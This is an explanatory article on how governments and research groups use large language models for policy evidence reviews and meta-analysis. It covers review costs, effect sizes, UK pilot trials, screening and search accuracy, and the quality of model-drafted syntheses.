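# Using large language models for evidence synthesis and meta-analysis in policy research

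## What a policy evidence review involves and where language models are used

Evidence synthesis means collecting the studies on a question and combining their results into one answer. A ministry that wants to know whether cash transfers keep children in school can seldom rely on a single trial, since trials in Niger and the Philippines may well give different results. Its analysts look for all the trials, judge the quality of each, and average the results where they are comparable. Governments, development banks and research groups now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude that produces text in response to written instructions, for parts of this work. They use the models to find studies, copy out the results, prepare those results for averaging and, lately, predict results that no study has reported.

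### The stages of a review

The strictest form of evidence review is the systematic review. Cochrane, whose handbook sets the standard in medicine, defines it as a review of a clearly formulated question that uses "systematic and explicit methods" to find, select and appraise the research. *Resource use during systematic review production varies widely* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ellen and colleagues, 2021) uses this definition. The Campbell Collaboration has the same role for social programmes.

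Reviewers start with the question and a protocol, a written plan that sets which populations, interventions, outcomes and study designs will count. Writing it first keeps them from changing the criteria once they know which studies favour which conclusion. An information specialist then writes queries for several databases, and the team adds reports from websites and from the reference lists of earlier reviews. The team screens titles and abstracts, then the full texts of the remaining records, and excludes most of what it found. Borah, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of the time and workers needed to conduct systematic reviews*, examined 195 medical reviews from a public register of protocols. The searches had returned between 27 and 92,020 records, and the median review kept fewer than 1% of the records it found.

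Reviewers extract defined items (sample sizes, what each group received, the effect estimates) from the remaining studies into a common table, a step social scientists often call coding. They also appraise each study, judging how much its design or conduct could have distorted the result, for instance because many people dropped out of one group. If the results are similar enough in kind, reviewers pool them into one estimate in a meta-analysis. The report then sets out the findings, with a diagram that accounts for every record the team discarded. Two people commonly do the screening and extraction independently and settle disagreements afterwards, which catches mistakes but doubles the labour.

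A rapid evidence review shortens this process to meet a policy deadline. The team typically searches fewer sources and uses one reader instead of the two in a systematic review. It may also appraise the studies less thoroughly, or describe the results without pooling them. *Rapid Evidence Assessment of the Literature (REAL©)*, a method for health care, relies on trained staff, explicit procedures and online systems to reduce the cost. Rapid reviews follow no single method, so anyone judging one has to look up which checks its team dropped.

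### What a review costs

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) write in *AutoSynthesis* that a systematic review takes more than 1,000 person-hours and often more than a year, figures commonly used to argue for automation. The underlying estimates vary widely. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found two simulations, one with a mean of 881 person-hours (243 to 1,752, depending on scope) and another with 1,312. Borah and colleagues cite a specialist firm's time logs from 37 meta-analyses, which took a median of 1,110 hours (range 216 to 2,518). The 195 reviews they analysed themselves took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication, with about five people on each. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *Transforming evidence synthesis*, put the cost of a systematic review at about US$140,000.

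Social policy reviews are no quicker. Pan, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of publication time in Campbell Systematic Reviews*, timed 186 Campbell reviews and found that more than 40% appeared over two years after their protocol, although Campbell expects the review to take 18 months. (They give the median wait for systematic reviews as 21 months in one place and 2.4 years in another, so the coarser figure is the safer one.)

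*Time to Complete a Meta-analysis* (2024), a planning guide from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), gives rules of thumb that assign 35% of the weeks to screening, 25% to coding, and 5% each to the protocol and the search. In the studies that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues reviewed, screening speeds ranged from 0.13 to 2.88 abstracts a minute, so a single pass through 9,000 records would take between 52 hours and more than 1,100, not counting a second reader. Selection and extraction together took about half the hours in one of the review's two simulations, while administration and planning took the largest share in the other. Even perfect automation of screening and extraction would therefore leave a team with something like half of its present work.

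In development economics, the main bottleneck is data extraction. A trained coder needs five to six hours to extract the data from one study, according to *Evidence Aggregation*, a project page from the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences. The World Bank runs a question-answering tool, ImpactAI, on evidence from more than 15,000 randomised trials. At five hours per study, extracting data from 15,000 trials would take one person 75,000 hours, or about forty years of full-time work. Many donors also want "living" reviews, which require further work because a team adds each new study as it appears.

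### Effect sizes, uncertainty and pooling

The World Bank team behind ImpactAI illustrates its extraction system with a trial in western Kenya. Some smallholder households received $500 by mobile phone and six weeks of farm training, and the researchers measured crop production in kilograms per hectare. Reviewers cannot average kilograms with exam marks or clinic visits, so they convert each result into an effect size, which puts the intervention's effect on a scale that is comparable across studies. The usual choice is Hedges' g, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (SD), with a slight correction for small samples. The SD measures how widely the outcome varies among participants. In the Kenyan trial g is 0.31, so the average harvest with the programme was 0.31 SD above the average without it. That is a large effect for this field, as the mean across the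 World Bank's database is 0.07 SD. When an effect is close to that mean, an extraction error of a few hundredths of an SD can be as large as the effect itself.

The standard error, 0.09 here, measures how much the estimate would vary across different samples of households. The 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.13 to 0.49. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval the same way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval that includes zero is consistent with the programme having had no effect.

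A pooled estimate is a weighted average of the effect sizes from several studies that gives more weight to more precise studies. Heterogeneity is how much the true effects differ between studies, beyond the variation due to chance. Most policy meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies and estimates the average.

Taherinezhad and colleagues had their automated system pool 20 estimates on whether messages written by language models persuade people better than control messages do. The average was 0.143 SD (interval 0.059 to 0.226), and the heterogeneity statistic attributed 88% of the variation between results to real differences and not to chance. On political topics the average was 0.182, and on health topics it was −0.018, indistinguishable from nothing. A health ministry that planned a campaign on the overall figure would be planning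 on an effect that the health studies do not support. (A human team that had pooled the evidence on the same question arrived at 0.020, with an interval that included zero.)

### How policy evidence differs from drug trials

Most of what researchers know about automating reviews comes from medicine, where the report of a typical drug trial is easy to process automatically. It compares two groups on a main outcome named in advance and gives the number of patients and the result for each group. Li and colleagues point out more generally that clinical trials follow standard procedures with well-defined outcomes, whereas study designs and data formats vary much more in education and the social sciences.

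Policy trials often test several versions of a programme, called treatment arms, at once. The Kenyan example has three arms, a control group and eight outcomes. That makes 24 estimates, reported in three of the paper's twelve tables, and a review of cash transfers may want only one or two of them. The World Bank team describes trials with dozens of arms and hundreds of outcome measurements.

Results usually come as regression tables. A regression is an equation that relates the outcome to the treatment while holding controls, such as age or district, constant. Economists print the treatment coefficient with its standard error in brackets underneath, then repeat the regression in the next column with different controls. A reviewer has to decide which column represents the study and find out what units the coefficient is in. The standard deviation needed for Hedges' g may be in a different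 table or an appendix, or missing. The reviewer also has to check whose effect each column reports, because some give the effect on everyone offered the programme and others only the effect on those who took it up, which is usually larger.

Many policy trials use a clustered design, which assigns whole villages, schools or clinics to a programme. Pupils in one school resemble each other, so 2,000 pupils in 40 schools provide less information than 2,000 pupils assigned one by one. If a study's authors ignored this, their standard error is too small and a meta-analysis will give the study too much weight. The World Bank system applies a correction where the authors did not.

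Some policy evidence never appears in a journal. 3ie, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, describes using evaluation reports, administrative databases, policy briefs and ministry websites in its work on a decade-long programme. Such documents have no standard abstract to screen, and a search of academic databases will miss most of them. Leaving them out can bias the average effect, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

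Human coders handle this variety partly through unwritten judgement. *Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Retnanto, Iddawela and Tan, 2026) compared language models with human coding at the Asian Development Bank and found that the human coders had been filtering results by criteria missing from their own coding manual. A model has only the manual to work from, so it lacks these criteria.

### What a language model does with a paper

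Software has helped reviewers for over a decade, mostly through older forms of machine learning. A reviewer marks some records as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns which words go with each mark and moves the records more likely to be relevant to the top of the list. The program can do only this task, and the reviewer still decides on each record.

A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It needs no examples from the review. The user supplies an instruction, such as "list every treatment arm and its sample size", and the text of the paper, which other software has usually converted from a PDF. The model then generates its answer one fragment at a time, each chosen according to its probability given all the text before it.

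If the conversion shifts a column in a table, the model works from the shifted version. Because the model chooses fragments partly by chance, the same request can return different studies or results on different days. The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science's Most Trusted Tool* reports this complaint from the literature on these tools. The model generates the numbers in its answer the same way it generates the rest of the text. They usually match the paper, because the paper makes its own numbers by far the most likely. But the model can also produce a plausible number that appears nowhere in the paper, and a reader can't tell the difference from the answer alone.

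AutoSynthesis, the system behind the persuasion example, runs a language model at nearly every stage and leaves the arithmetic to ordinary program code.

| Stage | Given to the model | Returned by the model | Left to ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and protocol | The research question, in a sentence | Comparison, inclusion criteria, outcomes, search terms | |
| Search | The protocol | Database queries | Running the queries, removing duplicates |
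| Screening | Full text and criteria | Include or exclude, with a reason | A keyword filter on titles and abstracts |
| Extraction | Full text | First a map of the paper's studies and outcomes, then the statistics for the relevant ones | |
| Appraisal | Extracted results and study details | A risk-of-bias rating | Tests for missing small studies |
| Pooling | | | Effect sizes, average, heterogeneity |
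| Report | Output of all earlier stages | A written report | Charts |

One complete run took about half an hour and cost around $1.50, but it started from only 28 records, so it is a poor guide to how long a review of normal size would take. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) gives a better idea of scale. Its system, tested on infectious-disease epidemiology, took 20 hours per disease to work through an average of 9,132 abstracts, 1,102 full texts and 395 extractions, compared with an estimated 385 hours of human labour. The developers say the system saves time in sorting evidence, but that models cannot yet replace expert judgement.

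### How much testing there has been

*Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026, Journal of Medical Internet Research) is the widest survey of the field. It is a scoping review, which maps existing research without pooling the results. It screened 7,841 records and included 222 articles, which together evaluated 65 tools. More than half of the articles dated from 2024. Title and abstract screening was covered in 137 articles, data extraction in 58 and searching in 42. OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 70.

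For anyone deciding whether to adopt a tool, the gaps in the evidence matter more than the totals. Only nine articles measured the workload a tool saved, and only one was a randomised trial. No article compared the older machine-learning tools with language models. Most of the tools were built for biomedical reviews, and Harasgama found little on the social sciences, partly because the review excluded tools that would not transfer to health research and searched no economics database. Its database search also ended in February 2025, before most of the systems described above existed. Li and colleagues reviewed only automated meta-analysis, up to August 2024, and found 61 studies. Two thirds were medical, and only one attempted the whole process.

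### Extraction and prediction

In extraction, a model finds a trial's results in an existing report, and a person can check them against the report. In prediction, a researcher describes a study to the model, including its intervention, its population and the outcome it will measure, but not its result, and the model forecasts the effect. In a variant of prediction, the model answers survey questions as if it were a person of a given age, income and country, and the researcher computes an effect from many such simulated participants.

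Reviewers can check an extracted effect against the paper it came from, but they can test a model's forecasts only by its track record on studies whose results are already known. That record means little if the results were in the model's training text, because the model may be reproducing them. An extracted effect also comes from an actual trial, whereas a forecast draws on whatever earlier research the training text contained. Adding a forecast to a meta-analysis as though it were another trial therefore risks counting old studies twice.

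Reviewers can easily get a forecast by accident when they ask for an extraction. If a reviewer asks for a standard error that the paper doesn't report, the model may supply a plausible value without labelling it as a forecast. AutoSynthesis guards against this with a second model call that looks for each extracted value in the paper and deletes those it cannot find. A human checker can do the same if the tool records the table or sentence from which it took each number.

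## Choosing which parts of a review to give to a model

Most tests of automated reviewing score one tool on one task. UK government departments have funded a few trials in which researchers used AI tools on a whole policy review and recorded where the tools helped. These trials are small and their tools are old, but they are closer to a policy team's situation than tests on drug-trial abstracts.

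### Where the hours went

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports the best documented trial. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began as a unit of the Cabinet Office, ran it between January and March 2024 for the departments responsible for culture and for science. Two junior researchers, one using AI and one not, each wrote a rapid evidence review on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both had been at BIT for about two years and had written evidence reviews before. They worked separately from the same brief, search terms, inclusion criteria and write-up template.

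One researcher used no AI. The other searched with Elicit and Consensus, two search engines for research papers that summarise their results, then uploaded the papers to Claude 2 for screening and summarising. This researcher drafted text with Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4, checked Claude's answers against the papers, and made the final decisions on which papers to include.

| Stage | Human only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) |
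|---|---|---|
| Finding papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing papers | 34 | 15 |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising after comments | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time. Analysing papers accounted for 19 of the 27 hours saved. The brief was to explain why new technology raises productivity, and economists tend to put that explanation late in a paper, so the researcher without AI had to read the papers to find it. The other researcher could ask Claude and then check the answer.

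Finding and selecting papers together took 33 hours without AI and 30 with it, including four hours spent trying out tools. Selection alone was slower with AI. Egan and colleagues say this is because the researcher without AI had often opened the papers while searching and already knew what was in them.

The AI-assisted draft took 36% less time to write, but senior staff at BIT and the two departments thought it weaker, and it needed almost nine more hours of revision than the draft written without AI. Writing and revising together took 45.5 hours with AI and 50.75 without, a saving of about 10%.

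### Two answers to one question

The researcher without AI listed 77 candidate papers and kept 20, while the AI-assisted researcher listed 35 and kept 22. Only four papers appear in both reviews. Half of the papers in the AI-assisted review concern the UK, compared with a fifth in the other, and eight date from 2000 to 2009, compared with one. The search engines explain part of the difference. When BIT put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no paper in common.

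Each review named six mechanisms and drew three conclusions. Egan and colleagues counted four of the mechanisms and two of the conclusions as similar in theme, but the matching is loose. On cost barriers, one of the shared themes, larger firms gain more in the human-only review because they can absorb the high cost of new technology. In the AI-assisted review, new technology lowers fixed costs, particularly for smaller firms. Whether a minister expected small firms to fall behind or catch up would therefore depend on which review they read.

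With only one person doing each review, nobody can separate the effect of the tools from the differences between the people. Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues found that screening speeds varied more than twentyfold between studies, so two researchers could easily differ by 23% without any AI. The low overlap in references also has no baseline, because BIT did not ask a second researcher to do the review without AI. On so broad a topic, two such researchers might also have cited only a handful of the same papers. Some of the senior readers knew which review was AI-assisted and said it made them more suspicious, which may have affected their view of the draft.

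The trial shows that a junior researcher could take a review from question to accepted report with these tools, and it records where the work stalled. Egan and colleagues suggest repeating it on several topics, scoring the references against a list agreed beforehand, or giving both researchers the same set of papers. The last would take little effort and would measure the analysis stage separately from the search. Newer models replaced Claude 2 and GPT-4 long ago, so the hours recorded in early 2024 are a poor guide to what a team would save now.

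### Complex questions

The UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office commissions rapid research from the Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD) programme. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten K4DD researchers tried AI tools on 19 of these commissions, and Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*. Fifteen of the 19 were rapid evidence reviews with six days of desk research each. The rest ranged from a one-day evidence summary to two reports with twenty days of research.

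Avis and colleagues do not name the three tools. One was a general chat assistant that works inside office programs, and another searched academic literature and extracted data from papers. The third, a program for managing systematic reviews, has only one completed assessment. After each commission, the researchers recorded which stages they had used the tool for and what they thought of it.

Researchers judged the tool "ideal" for four of the 19 commissions, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for eleven and "no use" for three. Most of the help came at the start. Researchers logged using the chat assistant nine times to clarify the scope of a question and eight times for preliminary reading, but only three times for writing. They used the research assistant for a wider range of tasks, including seven times each for searching and screening. Comments on speed had the highest ratio of positive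 to negative (44% to 6%), while comments on the quality of the output were more often negative (28%) than positive (22%).

The tools did worst on questions that combined several issues, the kind the Foreign Office usually asks. Many of its topics are new, very specific or politically contested, and the evidence on them is scattered. The research assistant favoured well-cited papers, typically by academics in the Global North, and the chat assistant could draw only on public information. For a question about local government in a low-income country, these limits can leave out the research done there. The programme's official summary, *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026), describes the tools' contribution as "currently limited, especially for complex or multifaceted queries".

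K4DD also failed to fit the systematic-review program into an existing product, a regular summary of new research on mpox. The researchers already had an established way of producing the summary, and Avis and colleagues think the program might have worked if they had designed the process around it from the start.

These are the opinions of ten people, with no timings or comparison group. The pilot also left out the part of the work where BIT saved the most time. Mostly for legal reasons, K4DD barred its researchers from uploading documents and from using AI to write review text, so they couldn't give a tool a PDF and ask questions about it, as BIT's researcher did. Many tools' terms allow users to upload only material whose copyright they own, and some make the user liable for the supplier's legal costs in a dispute. A review team has to find out whether it may upload papers before it plans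 anything else, because it can't give a model the analysis of papers without uploading them.

The pilot's tools are also dated, and Avis and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how quickly such tools have changed. In 2023, Haman and Školník asked ChatGPT for a literature review, found that two thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and advised against using it in research. Two years later they repeated the test with its Deep Research function, got real and influential papers, and reversed their advice.

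### Orientation or completeness

The UK Department for Business and Trade (now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Apolitical's *DBT Assist*) has built a prototype tool for the early stage, where K4DD found most of the benefit. *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (Lamond, Illescue and Pawelek, 2025) describes how it works. An analyst types in a research question, sets a date range and chooses whether to prefer open-access papers. The tool, which includes a language model, suggests themes and a structure for the assessment, then searches databases such as OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, for matching papers. It removes duplicates and any record without a title or an abstract, then lists the papers it recommends in a table with links and key details. The analyst still does the reading, the extraction and the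 writing.

The department's Central Analysis Team was testing the prototype in August 2025, and one user praised it for providing "a solid evidence base within minutes". Lamond and colleagues give no figures on how many relevant papers the tool finds or misses, and its users can't easily judge this because the table contains only the papers it found. The filter on abstracts is a particular risk for policy questions because it could drop evaluation reports and ministry documents that have no abstract.

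Missing papers may not matter for a first briefing. An official who quickly needs to know what sort of evidence exists on apprenticeship subsidies can use a list of fifteen good papers even if there are sixty. Missing papers do matter for a pooled estimate, because they can bias the average. *How can AI support responsive and rapid research scoping and evidence synthesis* (2025), from the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Healthy Ageing, describes a test of Elicit that three English health research centres designed around this distinction. In the first phase, they used Elicit to refine real policy questions and summarise the evidence on them, and the policy teams judged how useful the summaries were. In the second, the researchers tried to repeat a finished review on physical activity among older, disadvantaged people. Success in the first phase would not be a reason to expect success in the second.

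### Errors that nobody would notice

Giving a stage of a review to a model saves time only if checking the output takes less time than doing the work. How much checking a stage needs depends on how an undetected error would affect the review, so whether to use a model varies by stage.

| Stage | If an error goes unnoticed | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | The commissioner will probably object to the scope | A conversation |
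| Search | A missing study never appears at any later stage | A second search by another method |
| Screening, record wrongly kept | Someone discards it on reading the full text | Minutes |
| Screening, record wrongly rejected | The study is lost for good | Rereading a sample of the rejected records |
| Extraction | A wrong number enters the average and looks like the others | Looking up the table, if the tool recorded which one |
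| Appraisal | A weak study counts as a strong one | Reading the study's methods |
| Summary of one paper | The review misreports a finding | Reading the relevant pages |
| Synthesis | The conclusion is wrong | Reading most of the studies |

The errors that are hardest to catch are mostly omissions. If a model reports that a study covers Kenya, a reader can look for Kenya in the paper, but confirming that a study does not cover Kenya means checking the whole paper. In one case, Claude wrongly excluded the UK from a study's list of countries, when the paper mentioned it in a footnote. BIT's researcher found the mistake by opening the paper, which is practical with 35 papers but not with 9,000. Egan and colleagues found that Claude generally made more mistakes when the information was hard to find in the text.

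Nesta, a British innovation foundation that has owned BIT since 2021 according to the news site PublicTechnology, has built an evidence tool for policymakers called Policy Atlas. Nesta's *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that the developers first asked a language model to rate each document out of five stars, but the ratings were inconsistent and users could not tell how the tool had arrived at them. The model now only decides, from the title and abstract, what kind of evidence a document is (a systematic review, a trial, an expert opinion), and ordinary rules turn that category into a score.

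The best of the models the developers tried, GPT-5.2, classified 76.7% of 90 hand-labelled documents correctly. A document's category determines how the tool extracts its results and affects the score for each policy theme. Each theme's score starts from its highest-scoring qualifying document, so a single opinion piece misclassified as a trial could raise it, although the developers cap the scores of themes that rest on one study and filter out classifications with low model-reported confidence. They also show users the model's reason for each classification, so a user who doubts one can check it in the time it takes to read an abstract.

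A tool that does well at one stage of a review may do badly at the next. *Evaluating AI-Assisted Literature Review Platforms at Task-Level Against Human-Led Baselines* (2026), presented at the ISPOR Europe health-economics conference that November, compared tools on health literature reviews. The share of relevant records found when screening titles and abstracts (sensitivity) ranged from 46% to 100%, and accuracy in data extraction ranged from 30% to 81%. A policy team should expect at least as much variation, so it should decide stage by stage whether to use a model.

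Some of the work may already have been done. Someone who only wants the effects of a common programme, such as cash transfers, can first check a database of extracted results, such as the World Bank's.

### Drafting

Language models write fluent summaries of single papers, and a series of these summaries can look like a finished review. In a synthesis, the reviewer also has to explain what the studies together support, how strong that support is, and how to interpret studies that disagree. BIT published both of its reviews in full, the human-only *The impact of technology diffusions on growth and productivity* (2025) and the AI-assisted review of the same title (2025), so readers can see the difference.

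The human-only review orders its mechanisms roughly by strength of evidence and begins each one by weighing the studies. For the first mechanism, these are four papers that use a statistical technique for separating cause from correlation, a survey of more than 50 articles, and a large modelling study of US firms. The review then claims that productivity gains tend to arrive late because firms must first train staff and reorganise, and discusses the studies that bear on this claim. Much of this review also covers one study per paragraph, but those paragraphs help the reader assess a claim.

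The AI-assisted review lists its mechanisms without ranking them. Under the first, it reports a Dutch study in which digital investment helped initially less productive firms most, then a study of European firms in which digital technologies did more for firms that were already productive. The review doesn't mention this disagreement, which is the most important thing in the section for a government deciding whether to subsidise lagging firms.

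Senior readers of the AI-assisted draft found it repetitive and over-structured, though they did not trace these problems to particular passages. One compared it to an "undergrad essay", and they missed the "connective tissue" of the human review. Egan and colleagues blame the limited amount of text that Claude could hold at once, but this explanation largely no longer applies because current models can take in twenty papers together. The researcher's prompt was another cause, and it would still matter with current models. It asked for about one paragraph per source, each beginning with the year, the method and the industry, followed by the finding, with conclusions across sources only at the end of each subsection, and Claude followed it.

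Asking for the conclusions without the steps in between did not solve the problem. BIT also gave ChatGPT a 350-word brief, with the Consensus search tool attached, and asked for three or four policy implications. Egan and colleagues found the result sensible but too general to act on. ChatGPT made four recommendations, each supported by a single cited paper, the most recent from 2015.

A careful reader can find these faults without rereading every study. One test is to delete a paragraph about one study and see whether any other sentence has to change. In a synthesis, one usually does, because its claim rests partly on that study. Another test is to look for two studies with opposite findings and check whether the text explains why they differ. The reader can also count the studies behind a recommendation. Nesta's developers warn that fluent summaries can make weak or mixed evidence look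 more certain than it is, and counting is a quick way to catch that.

It is safer for a person to decide the claims, rank them and settle the conflicts before asking a model for prose. The model's text is then easy to check against the person's notes. BIT's researcher also used ChatGPT for the introduction and the methods section, where the content was already fixed. A public-health project funded by the Research Council of Norway spent 2025 mapping how its staff work before choosing two tasks for language models, one of which was drafting short research summaries in Norwegian for local authorities.

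A model can also criticise a person's draft. The Department for Business and Trade has a tool that checks submissions to ministers, and a policy adviser there liked how it questioned the clarity of the argument and the evidence behind it. Reading and dismissing a wrong comment takes the author about a minute.

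## Searching for and screening studies

### From a question to a list of records

Review teams search bibliographic databases with Boolean queries, which join search words with AND and OR. A query on cash transfers and schooling might be ("cash transfer*" OR stipend*) AND (school* OR enrol*) AND (random* OR "impact evaluation"), where the asterisk stands for any ending. The database returns exactly the records that match, so it misses a trial whose abstract calls the money a bursary. Anyone who has the query can run it again and check the result. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) notes that information specialists can spend weeks writing a good query.

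A large language model can write a search query from a research question in seconds, but in tests against human searchers, models have missed most of the relevant studies. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 comparisons of AI tools with people, nearly all in health. In the three that concerned searching, the tools missed between 68% and 96% of the relevant studies. In the largest, ChatGPT wrote queries for 112 searches and missed 68% to 92%, depending on which of five prompts the researchers used. Its queries were too narrow, although this meant that a reader had to go through only 9 to 19 records to find a relevant one, compared with 35 for the human queries.

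These three tests date from 2023 and 2024, and current models may write better queries. A later team repeated the 112-search experiment with newer versions of ChatGPT and open models and got significantly lower recall than the original. One difference is that the original researchers checked each query and asked for a new one when it was malformed, which any team can do.

Wills (2026) notes in *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools* that each database labels its records with its own set of standard subject headings, and that models invent headings that don't exist. Wills reckons that checking a model's translation of a query from one database to another would take about as long as doing the translation. Models are more useful for suggesting extra search terms, which a search specialist then tests, or for spotting misspellings in a finished query. Whoever writes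 the query, the team can test it by listing the relevant studies it already knows and counting how many the query retrieves.

Elicit and similar tools can add studies to the results of a Boolean search, but they return only the best matches, so they can't show that a search was complete.

Ordinary software then runs the queries and removes duplicates. In development research, 3ie's searches for three evidence maps returned about 221,000 records on agriculture, 117,000 on nutrition and 60,000 on resilience.

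### Judging titles and abstracts

The model receives each record's title and abstract along with the review's criteria, and returns a decision, usually with a reason. Cai, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this on four medical reviews in *Utilizing Large language models to select literature for meta-analysis shows workload reduction*, using one prompt per criterion. Each prompt required an answer of yes, no or not sure, with reasons.

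If a single "no" rejects a record, each added criterion is another chance to lose a relevant one. A model that judges each of five criteria correctly for 95% of the relevant records will keep only 77% of them (0.95⁵), if its errors on the criteria are unrelated. In Cai and colleagues' tests, the models kept 54% of the relevant records on average with all the criteria and 88% with the best subset. Some criteria caused most of the losses. In one review, GPT-4 recognised only 24% of the records that met the control group criterion, perhaps because many abstracts don't describe the control group. Economics abstracts can also omit whether a programme was randomised. Criteria like these are safer to judge from the full text.

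In *SciLitBench* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026), spelling out the inclusion and exclusion criteria in the prompt raised the main score by 29% compared with asking a general question about relevance. The score, F2, combines sensitivity and precision and gives more weight to sensitivity. The study tested 22 models with publicly available weights on a review of research about automating reviews, which had 42,981 records. Adding examples of earlier decisions to the prompt made no difference on average.

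Older screening tools, which learn from a team's own decisions, still have the advantage of ranking the records rather than giving a yes or no as a language model does, so a team with time left can read further down the list. Edwards, Song and colleagues (2023), in *ADVISE*, built one with 3ie for 3ie's evidence maps, which are grids that show which programmes and outcomes researchers have studied. With the tool, finding 80% of the relevant documents took 78% less reading than without it. The tool handled only English, so the team first removed text in other languages, and it worked best after training on 5,000 documents.

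### A worked example

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 200 are relevant, and a model screens them with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. It passes 190 of the relevant records and 980 (10%) of the 9,800 irrelevant ones. People then read 1,170 records instead of 10,000, and the review loses 10 relevant studies. At 89 seconds a record, an average Finnish researchers measured for human screeners, the reading time falls from about 247 hours to 29.

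Five in six of the records that people read will still be irrelevant, because irrelevant records far outnumbered relevant ones at the start. The model's accuracy, the share of all its decisions that were right, is 90%. A program that rejected every record would have an accuracy of 98%, so accuracy is very little help in deciding whether to use a tool.

The count of 10 lost studies is a minimum because it leaves out any that people miss when reading the 1,170 records. The next table is for a case where a person misses 10% of relevant records and never keeps an irrelevant one, and where people's mistakes are unrelated to the models' mistakes.

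| Arrangement | Titles and abstracts people read | Relevant studies lost | Records passed to full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 20,000 | 2 | 198 |
| One person, with the model as second reader | 10,000, and about 1,000 disagreements | 1 | 199 |
| Model as first filter, then one person | 1,170 | 29 | 171 |
| Model alone | 0 | 10 | 1,170 |

Using the model as a second reader, in place of one of two people, saves about half the reading. The model can only add to what the remaining person finds, as long as the team settles disagreements correctly. In practice, losses would be higher than in the table, because a vague abstract can mislead both the person and the model. Still, this arrangement is the easiest to defend for a systematic review that will pool its results.

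Using a model as a first filter saves far more work, but nobody will ever look at the studies it wrongly excludes. The fair comparison is often with a narrower search. A team that can read only 1,200 records might otherwise narrow its query until the database returns that many, which may well lose more than 10 of the 200 relevant studies. Rapid reviews routinely narrow their searches this way, usually without measuring how many studies they miss.

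If the model screens alone, someone has to obtain 1,170 papers for full-text review, 980 of them irrelevant, unless the model also judges the full texts. AutoSynthesis, which uses no human screeners, missed relevant studies.

### Which studies go missing

Losing ten of 200 studies changes a meta-analysis little if those ten resemble the rest. Suppose all 200 carry equal weight and their average effect is 0.07 SD. If the lost ten also average 0.07 SD, the pooled estimate stays the same and its standard error grows by less than 3%. Even if none of the ten found any effect, the average of the other 190 rises only to 0.074 SD.

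But many records that pass abstract screening are excluded after full-text review. If only 40 of the 200 are eligible, and the ten lost studies with no effect are among them, the average of the remaining 30 is 0.093 SD, a third too high. The ten may also be the only studies from one region, and the review would then wrongly report a gap in the evidence there.

Screening errors cluster. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* (2025), a study by the drug company Merck and the developer of the screening tool being tested, compared a GPT-4 system with experts on 160 abstracts about the cost-effectiveness of vaccines. The tool wrongly rejected 12 of the 119 relevant abstracts. It mistook five of them for randomised trials, which the review excluded, in some cases because the abstract mentioned another study's trial. It rejected two more English-language papers as non-English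 because the research took place in a country where English is not the main language, even though the developers had already reworded the prompt to prevent this. In a review of development programmes, the same mistake would remove studies from the countries the review is about.

Human screeners also wrongly exclude studies. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* found only three studies of these errors. Two linked them to uninformative abstracts, and one to the language of publication.

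### Comparisons with human screeners

In the screening tests that Clark and colleagues reviewed, models wrongly rejected between 0% and 29% of the relevant records (median 10%) and wrongly kept between 1% and 83% of the irrelevant ones (median 28%). The paper's abstract seems to swap these figures, but its results table is clear. In the example above, the median rates would mean losing 20 studies and having people read about 2,900 records. Clark and colleagues rated most of the tests as open to bias, mainly because the researchers already knew the right answers or adjusted their prompts along the way.

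The wording of the prompt shifts the balance between missing relevant records and keeping irrelevant ones. On five medical reviews with 22,665 records, screening with a balanced prompt kept 87% of the relevant records and 48% of the irrelevant ones. Screening with a prompt written for high sensitivity kept 98% of the relevant records but also 83% of the irrelevant ones, which saves hardly any reading.

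Human screeners, whose decisions are the standard for judging models, also make mistakes. In one radiology test, general physicians found 62% of the relevant records and ChatGPT found 95%, but ChatGPT also kept 35% of the irrelevant records, compared with 2% for the physicians. In *ReviewGenie*, a test on speech and language disorders, researchers reread 24 abstracts that people had included and the model had rejected, without knowing who had made which decision. They concluded that the model had been right about all 24.

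Newer models are not reliably better at screening. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, tested models on 24 reviews with 34,528 records. On a 5% sample, eight recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, missed 59% of the relevant papers on average, while seven older models missed 49%. The recent models are stricter. Claude Opus 4.7 found only 38% of the relevant papers, though three quarters of the papers it kept were relevant. The older GPT-4o found 64%, and about half of the papers it kept were relevant.

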